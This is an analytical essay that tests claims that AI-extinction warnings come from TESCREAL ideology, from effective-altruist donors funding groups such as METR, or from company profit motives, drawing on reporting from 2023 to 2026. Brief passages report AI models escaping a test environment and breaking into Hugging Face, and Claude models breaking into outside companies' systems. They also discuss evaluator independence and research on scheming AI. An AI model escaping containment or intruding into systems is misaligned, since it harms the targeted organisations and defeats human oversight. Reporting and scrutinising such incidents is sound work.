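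This conclusion doesn't need the history of eugenics. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reaches a similar one from researchers' disagreements over what AGI is and what it is for. The conclusion is also partly right. A company can get a definite answer when it tests whether a particular model helps a novice make a biological weapon, but no collection of such tests shows that a system able to do almost anything is safe in every use. Gebru and Torres therefore have a good objection to anyone who promises "safe AGI", but a weaker one to a company that sets limits on specific capabilities.

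### Does the ancestry matter?

The most serious charge in the paper is that racist, ableist and sexist attitudes from the eugenics movement remain widespread among the people building AGI. The evidence includes a 1996 message to the Extropians' list in which Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The message also contained a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023. His 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, as one way civilisation could decline, though he expected other developments to make this irrelevant long before evolution could have much effect. In 2023, when Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4, they took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper statement. Its signatories were responding to the uproar over *The Bell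 Curve*, a book that suggested genes partly explain racial gaps in IQ scores.

We can learn a good deal about Bostrom in the 1990s from these documents, but much less about what is widespread among AI researchers. That would take a survey of their attitudes, with a comparison group from other technical fields. The Microsoft researchers used the borrowed definition to judge a chatbot and drew no conclusions from it about groups of people. Legg's formula doesn't refer to human groups either.

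Arguing from an idea's origins is also a problem in general, because an idea can lose the purpose it started with. Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression partly to serve eugenics, and auditors now use both to detect racial bias in algorithms. A critic therefore has to show that the objectionable content is still there. Origins are also easy to find. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism to the movement's roots, and Geraci's comparison suggests a much older religious model. All of these may be real influences, but each explains less as more are added.

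A shared intellectual origin is also weak evidence of cause. The researchers who named the field of artificial intelligence in 1955 already hoped to reproduce every feature of human intelligence in a machine, and Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Both the ambition and the fear therefore predate the first issue of *Extropy* by more than three decades.

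Gebru and Torres could reasonably point out that by the 1990s most AI researchers were working on narrower problems, and that the people who revived the original aim included the transhumanist Goertzel and his former employee Legg. Goertzel and Legg popularised the term "AGI" in the 2000s. The thesis is fairly persuasive about who revived the ambition and gave it its current name, but it is only part of the explanation. Torres accepts this in the Truthdig article, which says that profit also drives Google and Microsoft.

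### Safety as a respectable face

Gleiberman argues that transhumanists got their technologies onto the agendas of governments and universities by learning to present them as humanitarian work. At first they stressed the lives that the technologies would save. In 2002 Yudkowsky's institute asked donors whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else, and a few years later Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns to cure ageing, pointed out that more than 100,000 people a day die of causes that hardly ever kill the young. These appeals still promoted the technology openly, so critics could call them naively optimistic.

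Gleiberman argues that warnings worked better because they countered that charge in advance. Research on making AGI safe also rests on the assumption that somebody will build AGI, which leaves out the question of whether to build it. She finds the same assumption in Bostrom's interviews. He said in 2018 that superintelligence will happen unless some disaster destroys us first, and that the question is how to arrange good conditions for it. Yet in 2015 he had said it would be "a huge tragedy" if machine intelligence were never developed. Gleiberman points out that this worry makes sense only if people could decide not to develop it.

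Gleiberman's best single document for the early period is Hughes's 2002 advice to stress safety. She has much more evidence for the later period. Her 2023 paper, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, draws on 4,836 public documents and four years of reading the movement's forums without taking part. She did not interview members because she expected them to be less candid with her than with one another.

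She found that effective altruists talked about poverty to the public and about existential risk among themselves. In a 2011 forum exchange about the organisation that became 80,000 Hours, a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can advised it to talk about "lives saved" in public and let committed members hear about existential risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism later described its outreach as a funnel through which it hoped to move people towards the core. A 2017 survey of the movement reported that new members typically first supported work on poverty and grew more interested in AI later. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that sending money to Africa was the only thing instantly recognisable as good, and that including AI in the public message was "just shooting yourself in the foot".

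This is strong evidence that some leaders managed what newcomers heard. The philosopher Sebo (2024) takes a milder view. He hypothesizes that effective altruism is "partly esoteric", because people trying to do the most good often do better by aiming at something more immediate, but he says the question is empirical and that he cannot fully answer it. Some members disliked the practice. Gleiberman quotes the blogger Ozy Brennan, who complained in 2017 that people who gave only to MIRI were writing introductions full of poverty examples. By 2019 a guide for local groups was warning against anything that might feel like a "bait and switch".

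However, Gleiberman's two papers are hard to fit together. She describes talk of AI danger in one as respectable cover for transhumanism, and in the other as an embarrassment that itself needs cover, which malaria nets provide. Both could be true of different audiences, since a warning that impresses an Oxford committee may put off a student who wants to help the poor. But leaders who had adopted the warnings for public relations would hardly have spent years keeping them from the public. The documents fit better with people who believed the warnings and thought outsiders would find them strange. Gleiberman herself writes that she has "no doubt" that everyone working under the banner believes they are doing good. Her thesis is therefore better read as a claim about what safety language achieved than about why anyone first used it.

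### How the community keeps itself going

In the same issue of *First Monday*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) published a narrower study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examine four practices to understand how it maintains itself.

Online forums and career advice bring people in. The researchers imagine a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, finds the forums, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models. In the evenings she reads safety papers on the same forums. Her beliefs, friends and job all come from one source. The story involves selection as well as influence, because she went looking for people who shared her worries.

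Forecasting turns a vague fear into numbers. When members estimate the year AGI will arrive or the probability of disaster, funders and officials can plan around the estimates, and other members can cite them. The numbers can make a guess look more solid than it is, but they can also embarrass the forecaster if the predicted year passes without AGI.

Research papers turn moral concern into technical problems that a programmer can work on. Many of them circulate on the forums, whether or not they also appear in academic journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related criticism from a friendlier position, arguing that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, leaving behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths.

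Prizes pay outsiders to work on questions that the community has chosen. One contest that Gleiberman describes offered students up to $15,000 for a short essay on *The Precipice*, Ord's book about existential risk. That could plausibly spread the book's ideas, but a prize can also reward dissent. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of AI risk, in either direction.

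Ahmed and colleagues describe a network, and insiders mostly agree with their description. guneyulasturker, a user of the movement's forum, says that AI safety emerged from the effective altruism community and that many people think its training schemes produce too many researchers. Another post, *AI safety undervalues founders*, criticises 80,000 Hours for giving researchers more attention than people who start organisations.

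The description does not show whether the community is wrong. Cancer researchers also have career advisers, prizes and journals in which they write for one another, and these practices would sustain a justified concern as well as a mistaken one. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the parallel community of AI ethics researchers in depth, so we cannot tell from their work whether AI safety is more closed than neighbouring fields. They do explain how an agenda could outlast its founders, and how hiring could bring it to a company whose chief executive has no tie to any movement.

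### What the thesis predicts about safety agendas

If one ideology drives the AI companies, we would expect their safety agendas to put distant catastrophe ahead of discrimination, working conditions and concentrated power. The astronomical waste argument holds that no harm that leaves humanity's long-term potential intact is nearly as bad as one that destroys it. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page about the paper, quotes the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman as saying that people guided by justice and representation would pay more attention to whom AI systems include and exclude.

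If the claim is true, safety agendas should also favour technical fixes over not building AGI, because a believer who never builds it gives up the paradise. Gleiberman compares alignment research and research on making AI more capable to a good cop and a bad cop working towards the same result. One of her examples is Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist who shared a $1.1 million safety grant from Open Philanthropy and co-founded Covariant, which makes robots that replace warehouse workers. The example is suggestive but does not show that the grant had anything to do with the robots.

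The way AI safety researchers describe their field shows some sign of the expected pattern. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the idea that AI safety covers any work meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and find that safety researchers often talk as though it meant preventing catastrophes from future systems. They think this is a mistake and would also count work on bias and privacy. But their objection is to where researchers draw the boundary, and researchers can draw it narrowly for more ordinary reasons than ideology, since specialists in most fields think their own problem is the central one.

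Neither prediction is unique to the thesis. A company that cared only about sales would also prefer technical fixes to not building its product. There is some evidence against the prediction about power, since in 2017 Sutskever warned Musk about an AI dictatorship, and Dario Amodei has written about the dangers of extreme wealth. But these are only remarks, and what companies test and publish is better evidence of their safety agendas.

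### Believers who disagree

The most direct reply to Gebru and Torres is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024) by Brennan, the blogger whom Gleiberman quotes. Brennan compares Yudkowsky with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, both of whom Gebru and Torres put in the bundle. Yudkowsky thinks that AGI built with present knowledge would kill everyone and wants to stop AI research indefinitely. Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths of those it could have saved. A company cannot decide whether to slow down by following an ideology that includes both men.

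Brennan grants that the label is partly right, because the two men agree that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to decide the future and that our descendants should spread through space. Republicans and Democrats likewise share assumptions about voting and free speech that a medieval peasant would find remarkable. Naming the shared assumptions helps outsiders follow the argument. But the label "liberal democracy" does not predict which party someone votes for. Brennan also thinks Torres often treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding all of them.

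Brennan isn't neutral. *Asterisk*, the magazine that published the essay, began as a project of Effective Ventures, the charity behind much of the effective altruist movement. Torres has renounced longtermism and may be too quick to see it everywhere. Neither fact settles the dispute. The writer R.U. Sirius, a long-time associate of transhumanism, shared Brennan's doubt, and in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* he asked Torres whether many people really accept the whole bundle.

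Gebru and Torres have two replies. The first is that their claim is about the ideas behind the AI race, not about what everyone involved believes. Globaia, following their paper, notes that not everyone linked to these ideologies believes all of them, and that many people working on AI are unaware of being close to them. Torres made the second reply when writing about effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI as fast as possible. Torres said that the accelerationists' and the effective altruists' visions of the future are "more or less identical".

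That second reply is probably true of many leading figures, and it preserves the idea of a shared vision. But a safety agenda is about what to do now, and if people with the same distant hopes can disagree completely about that, their hopes don't determine the agenda.

Brennan suggests that people's priorities depend on their factual beliefs instead. On this view, people who expect AI to drive us extinct within 30 years worry about AI, people who don't expect this worry more about climate change, and the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". This goes a little too far. If the chance of extinction is 1%, the expected toll among the 8 billion people now alive is 80 million deaths, which is reason enough to act whatever one thinks of future generations. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000, far fewer than malaria kills in a year, and only someone who counts the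 unborn would put AI first. So longtermism matters most to people who think the risk is tiny, and Brennan observes that hardly anyone who works on AI risk thinks that.

People who want AGI stopped are a harder test for the thesis, which predicts that believers will avoid that option. Yudkowsky is about as central to the bundle as anyone, yet in 2023 he called for global limits on AI that governments would enforce with airstrikes on rogue data centres, according to *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* in The New Atlantis. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for closing the gates to AGI and superintelligence and describes what to build instead. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the charity that Musk funded in 2015. Torres, the bundle's leading critic, has also supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, according to Brennan.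 So on the most important practical question, whether to stop AGI, Yudkowsky is closer to Torres than to Andreessen.

Gleiberman quotes a 2018 footnote by Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, saying that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping us out. Soares now campaigns to stop anyone from building AGI, but he may still hold that view. Yudkowsky's institute wants a halt only until someone solves alignment, so these believers may still want the paradise they hope AGI will bring. But a company that followed their advice today would shut down its most advanced projects, and no AI company's safety agenda includes that.

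## The claim that donors built the concern

Funding from a few rich donors is a simpler explanation for the companies' talk of extinction than a shared ideology. These donors pay researchers to study catastrophic risk, evaluators to test for it, journalists to write about it and policy staff to brief politicians on it. Officials then hear the same warning from the AI companies and several apparently independent sources, and take it for a consensus.

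The statistical reasoning behind this suspicion is sound. Suppose that *n* groups each estimate a risk, and that the errors of any two groups have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates is then only as informative as the average from

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent groups. With ten groups and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. A common donor could raise the correlation by choosing groups that already agreed (selection) or by leading them to agree (influence). But the discount applies only to the agreement between groups. If one of them publishes evidence that outsiders can check, the evidence is as good as it would have been with any other donor.

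### Who pays for AI safety

Moskovitz and Tuna give more to AI safety than any other donors. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in December 2024 that more than half of the field's philanthropic money came from their foundation, Good Ventures, which gives mostly on the advice of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Totals for the field are imprecise because people disagree about what counts as AI safety work. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, or roughly $100 million a year. The *Funders* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists at least $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, including a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026.

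Other donors have become more important. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, announced $71 million in new commitments over about six months in 2026. METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its supporters. Coefficient Giving's share of the field may have fallen since Todd made his estimate. It is still large enough to matter to almost anyone in AI safety who needs a grant.

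The couple has given less to AI than to global health, which received most of the more than $4 billion they had given away by November 2025, according to an Associated Press interview in The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice*. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says the same of the whole movement in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

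The order of events also counts against the idea that these donors created the fear. Yudkowsky, Legg and Bostrom were worried years before Open Philanthropy took up the cause in 2015, and Bostrom's book helped persuade Karnofsky before that funding began. Earlier donors such as Thiel and Tallinn did keep Yudkowsky's institute going, however, and without them less might have been written about the risk. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who attended an effective altruist conference in October 2026, told Khaleej Times that without "those pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously even today. He meant this as praise, but the critics believe roughly the same thing.

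### Fellows in Congress

The donors' critics have their best documentary evidence on Congress. In autumn 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022, and the first group of fellows cost nearly $3 million. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay government staff this way.

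Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the main allies on AI legislation of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or send fellows to particular offices. His reply is hard to reconcile with a recruitment document from August 2022, in which Open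 Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also wrote, however, that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not that any fellow changed a bill. Young's office said its fellow did little on AI, and the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on a law about computer chips.

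The think tank RAND is a stronger case. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy granted it $5.5 million for research on AI risk. That month Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, circulated a plan for licensing AI developers. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND said that the plan was not yet final and that donors cannot influence its conclusions. Donors may not have influenced the plan, but a researcher at an institution that Open Philanthropy funded was quietly promoting a policy that others in the network supported. Congress never passed a licensing law, and the companies that critics expected to benefit disagreed about the idea. Altman had urged Congress to require licences, while Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed them because the idea "looks like picking winners".

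### The campaign of 2026

Most of the critics in Politico's reporting had been academics and ethics watchdogs. By 2026 the same argument was coming mainly from the American right and was directed at Anthropic.

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative campaign group, had published its report by June. In the report's summary, *The $43 Billion Machine*, group president Aiden Buzzetti describes a network of effective altruist donors and Anthropic insiders that has spent $5.9 billion and committed another $37.8 billion. The group wants Congress to override state AI laws, and Buzzetti cites the network as a reason to do so.

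Some of its figures come from public records. Moskovitz does give heavily to Democrats ($135 million, by the group's count, and nothing to Republicans), and Coefficient Giving publishes its grants. The headline total is much less well supported. About 86% of it is $37.8 billion, exactly the figure Transformer had calculated for the Anthropic founders' pledges when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Those pledges are revocable and name no recipients. Of the $5.9 billion already spent, $3.9 billion is Coefficient Giving's total for all its causes, including global health. The donors listed also include Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, whose donations to Democrats are a matter of record. But he argued against slowing AI down in his 2025 book *Superagency*, so those donations are hardly evidence of a plot to spread fear of AI.

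The campaign grew quickly in September. On the 8th the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that called for a pause in AI research and drew about 170 million views. On the 12th Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He also proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators such as METR work inside them with the same access as employees. Two days later Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances.

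In a post that drew nearly 5 million views, Bass (2026) claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares enrich his foundation, and that the foundation funds both METR and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. In Bass's account, the journalism frightens people, METR offers itself as the remedy, and Anthropic gains from both. He wanted Congress to investigate. There is no sign that he had money at stake, but his politics are plain in the post, where he accuses Anthropic of "pushing anti-AI propaganda at a state level" and warns that China will win if American companies slow down. Protos found $3.7 million in direct grants to Tarbell from Coefficient Giving, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says its donors have no control over what its journalists write, and Bass named no article that would have been different with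 another donor.

Officials were already attacking the movement. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" several hours before Bass's audit appeared, and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, who was still advising him, attacked what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), Sacks claims that groups linked to effective altruism are pushing for rules that could handicap America against its competitors. The grants and lobbying are real, but Sacks is inferring that they explain why people fear AI.

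Sacks is also a venture capitalist. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. He denied any conflict of interest. The administration had its own reasons to want the warnings discredited. According to Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026), it feared losing ground to China and thought a slowdown might bring down the stock market.

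The next contribution came from DataRepublican, a pseudonymous conservative who traces nonprofit funding and sells newsletter subscriptions. The night before releasing a map of the effective altruist network, DataRepublican published an essay explaining the project. Such a map can show that money or staff moved between two organisations, but not what either did in return. The essay is mostly about belief. In it, DataRepublican argues that effective altruists multiply an infinite loss by any probability above zero, and that they would be "just as scared" in a world without AI. The second claim fits the record poorly. Effective altruists had the same philosophy in 2011, when Karnofsky was turning down Yudkowsky's institute and the movement's main charities were collecting for the poor. DataRepublican's deeper objection is religious, that people who try to calculate the future are putting themselves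 in God's place. That is a reason to reject effective altruism, but it doesn't bear on whether AI is dangerous.

Later that month the memo by a Trump political adviser reached the White House. Curi and Caputo quote its claim that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without tying any of them directly to Dario Amodei. The pipeline claim is an interpretation, unlike the family ties the memo also lists.

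Forlini reports that hostility to AI apparently grew after this campaign of attacks began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Concern this widespread cannot come mainly from people who received grants from Coefficient Giving, although some of those concerned may have read articles by journalists whom Tarbell supports.

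### Tracing the money to METR

Bass's charge against METR is specific enough to test. He says that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares went to Good Ventures and make up most of its wealth, that Good Ventures provides the overwhelming share of funding for METR and its allies, and that METR therefore cannot risk hurting Anthropic.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Moskovitz and Tuna, would not say which nonprofit now holds their Anthropic shares, according to a New York Times article of 19 November 2026 quoted at length in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Moskovitz has written that the shares are "entirely in our foundation", and Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that they did not go to Coefficient Giving itself. Good Ventures is the obvious candidate, but Protos found that its latest available tax filing groups private investments under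 general headings and does not mention Anthropic.

Bass's figure of more than $7.7 billion for the shares is best read as an upper limit. Forbes estimated that the couple had donated up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. The Good Ventures filing shows $10.1 billion in total assets. If that total predates most of the rise in Anthropic's value, as seems likely, adding the shares would bring it to about $17.8 billion. Anthropic would then make up about 43% of the foundation's wealth, a large share but less than the majority that Bass alleges.

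The link from Good Ventures to METR is the weakest part of the chain. METR names about 20 funders and thanks "many others", but does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding collaborative housed at TED, which raised about $38 million for a joint project by METR and RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts its own share at about $17 million. Some of Moskovitz's money could still reach METR indirectly, because some of the named funders pool many people's donations.

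Bass also wrote that the evaluator METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR says it has never accepted funding from an AI company, and it now refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from some of these employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. AI companies do give METR free use of their models, which would otherwise cost it a lot of money.

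METR has other financial links to Anthropic's investors that are easier to document than the one Bass describes. It thanks Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and individuals from Jane Street for donations. Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, who supplies most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, both invested in Anthropic's first big round, and Jane Street bought some of FTX's shares in Anthropic. Some of METR's donors therefore have closer ties to Anthropic than its ban on company money might suggest, but others, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, have no obvious financial interest in Anthropic.

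Moskovitz has not behaved like an investor protecting a stake. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he told the Times that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier "should slow down and stop racing". Because he gave the shares to a nonprofit, he no longer gains personally when the price rises, but some conflict of interest remains. A higher price gives the nonprofit more to give away, and the groups it funds can reasonably hope for larger grants.

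### What METR's findings look like

A financial link gives an evaluator a motive for bias but does not show that any finding changed. If METR were protecting Anthropic, we would expect its reports to be more lenient than the evidence warrants, and more lenient toward Anthropic than toward its rivals. They might also become more lenient as Anthropic's shares rose in value.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Claude models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was small and poorly framed, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's reviewers wrote that they would probably have disagreed with the conclusion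 on Anthropic's evidence alone, but they accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. An evaluator trying to protect Anthropic would be unlikely to publish so much criticism, but a suspicious reader could answer that criticizing a survey does Anthropic little harm when METR still agrees that the risk is "very low".

METR's next major report on Anthropic appeared on 5 November, two weeks before the shares began trading. Its researchers had spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and thought that help from AI itself explained much of the increase, according to an Associated Press story that Scripps News carried as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The estimate was uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3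 times.

The timing makes this finding a poor test of Bass's charge. It would alarm someone afraid of AI but please someone about to buy the shares, so either a protective evaluator or an honest one could have published it. A remark by Ajeya Cotra is a better test. She joined METR from Open Philanthropy, the kind of career Bass finds suspicious. Yet in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she said that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. That was awkward for a company about to sell shares to the public, especially coming from an evaluator it had praised.

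The clearest admission of restraint comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which its staff say they sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to their main assessment. They also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, and set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. METR stands by its conclusions. But we would need a comparison between companies to find out whether METR favours Anthropic, so its restraint makes Bass's charge harder to prove or disprove.

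METR was careful with all the companies in that assessment, including some in which its donors have no known stake, which suggests that the pressure comes from its need for access. In November Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind the estimate of its speed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons may be true, but Anthropic still decided what the public could read about an assessment of itself.

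Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a better case against METR's independence than Bass does, and hardly relies on the donors to make it. METR is small, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. In September, Anthropic engaged METR to investigate after Claude models had broken into several outside companies' systems during tests. The terms were generous, giving METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period in question. But the agreement ran for eight weeks and could continue only if both sides consented, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic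 reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Replacing METR's donors would not remove the need for Anthropic's consent, but a law giving evaluators a right of access would.

### Complaints from inside the field

People who take AI risk seriously also worry about the shared funding. Transformer found that most nonprofits in alignment research depend on donors with strong ties to effective altruism, because government agencies have shown little interest in the field. People in the field often fund, employ, live with and date one another, which makes it easy to mistake groupthink for truth.

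Donors do seem to affect which methods researchers favour. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal parts do, quickly attracted many trainees and grants. Hendrycks, xAI's adviser, called this interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming" AI, systems that hide their aims, with the ape language experiments of 50 years ago, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what chimpanzees did. The group still supports studying scheming, but with stricter methods.

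These complaints describe a field that may be bad at catching its own mistakes, which is a lesser charge than inventing a danger for money and has better evidence behind it. Transformer's article is slight evidence against the idea that donors control the message. Tarbell publishes Transformer and Coefficient Giving is its main funder, yet the article criticised that funder's circle and detailed METR's personal ties. One article cannot settle how free the journalists are, because a donor might tolerate some criticism to make the rest of the coverage more credible.

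### Money against AI rules

Opponents of AI rules have rich donors too. In August 2025 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a campaign group called Leading the Future with commitments of more than $100 million, about as much as Coefficient Giving was spending on AI in a year. The group wants a single national policy instead of differing state laws, and the first opponent it named was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Its main donors own parts of AI companies, so their interest is more direct than that of a foundation whose grants might one day grow.

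The test for METR also applies here. Investors who cared only about their returns would oppose costly rules and prefer one lenient national law to many strict state ones. People who sincerely believed that state laws would hold back a useful technology would do the same, so we cannot infer the investors' motives from the policy they support. Anyone who dismisses METR because of Moskovitz's shares should, to be consistent, dismiss Sacks because of his investments, and neither dismissal would be evidence of how dangerous AI is. METR does differ from a campaign group because it publishes findings that can embarrass the companies its donors have invested in. A campaign group exists to promote its donors' position, so nobody expects it to publish evidence against that position.

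Company money can also make AI look safer than it is. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company sets a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million directly to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI rules. Critics who want to show that Anthropic's money is promoting regulation could cite that donation without tracing funds through a chain of foundations. OpenAI's leaders have ended up on both sides. Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, while Altman joined the calls to slow AI development in September 2026, as Curi and Caputo report.

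## The claim that warnings serve the companies' business

An AI company could warn about extinction simply because the warnings help it make a profit, even if it shares no movement's philosophy and takes no donor's money. Critics on the left and right both say this, though they usually point to different sources of profit.

### What a warning could be worth

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that AGI had become central to how AI companies raise money. A company that says AGI is close can justify huge spending on chips and data centres, and can treat the faults of its present models as temporary. In AI Now's view, fear helps sell AGI as much as hope does, because a machine that could end civilisation must be extremely capable. AI Now quotes OpenAI's December 2015 launch announcement, in which the company said it was equally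 hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society and how much it could damage it.

Such a warning need not frighten investors. Let *x* be the probability that AI kills everyone, and let *A* and *S* be the values of a share in an AI company and a share in a supermarket chain if it doesn't. Both shares are worthless if everyone dies, so on average they are worth (1 − *x*)*A* and (1 − *x*)*S*. Their ratio is *A*/*S* whatever *x* is, so the warning gives an investor no reason to switch to supermarkets. If it also convinces him that AI is more powerful than he thought, *A* goes up. But a call to slow down lowers *A* if anyone acts on it, because slowing down delays the products that investors are paying for.

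AI Now also argued that the companies were exaggerating the power of their models. That claim has held up poorly since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The models' power is real, though the companies may still profit from advertising it.

AI Now's second complaint is that the race to AGI distracts governments, giving them "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives. That would benefit any company whose current products cause trouble and harm the workers, artists or patients affected. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines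 about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Legislators have limited time, however, so the warnings could still crowd other harms out of a committee's agenda. The warnings have not protected Anthropic in court, where it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books.

The American right mostly makes a third argument, about regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Sacks said in May 2025 that losing control of AI was a legitimate worry but that companies were hyping it without evidence, and in October he accused Anthropic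 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

The mechanism depends on costs that do not shrink with company size. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an outside evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 rate. A start-up with sales of $50 million could not pay a quarter of that. But a small company would presumably need fewer evaluators, and a law can exempt small companies altogether, so whether a rule favours large companies depends on how legislators write it.

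According to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*, Amodei replied to Sacks in October 2025 that Anthropic works with tens of thousands of start-ups and that harming them would make no sense. His reply addresses the start-ups that buy Claude, but not those that compete with Anthropic by training their own models or adapting free ones.

### September 2026

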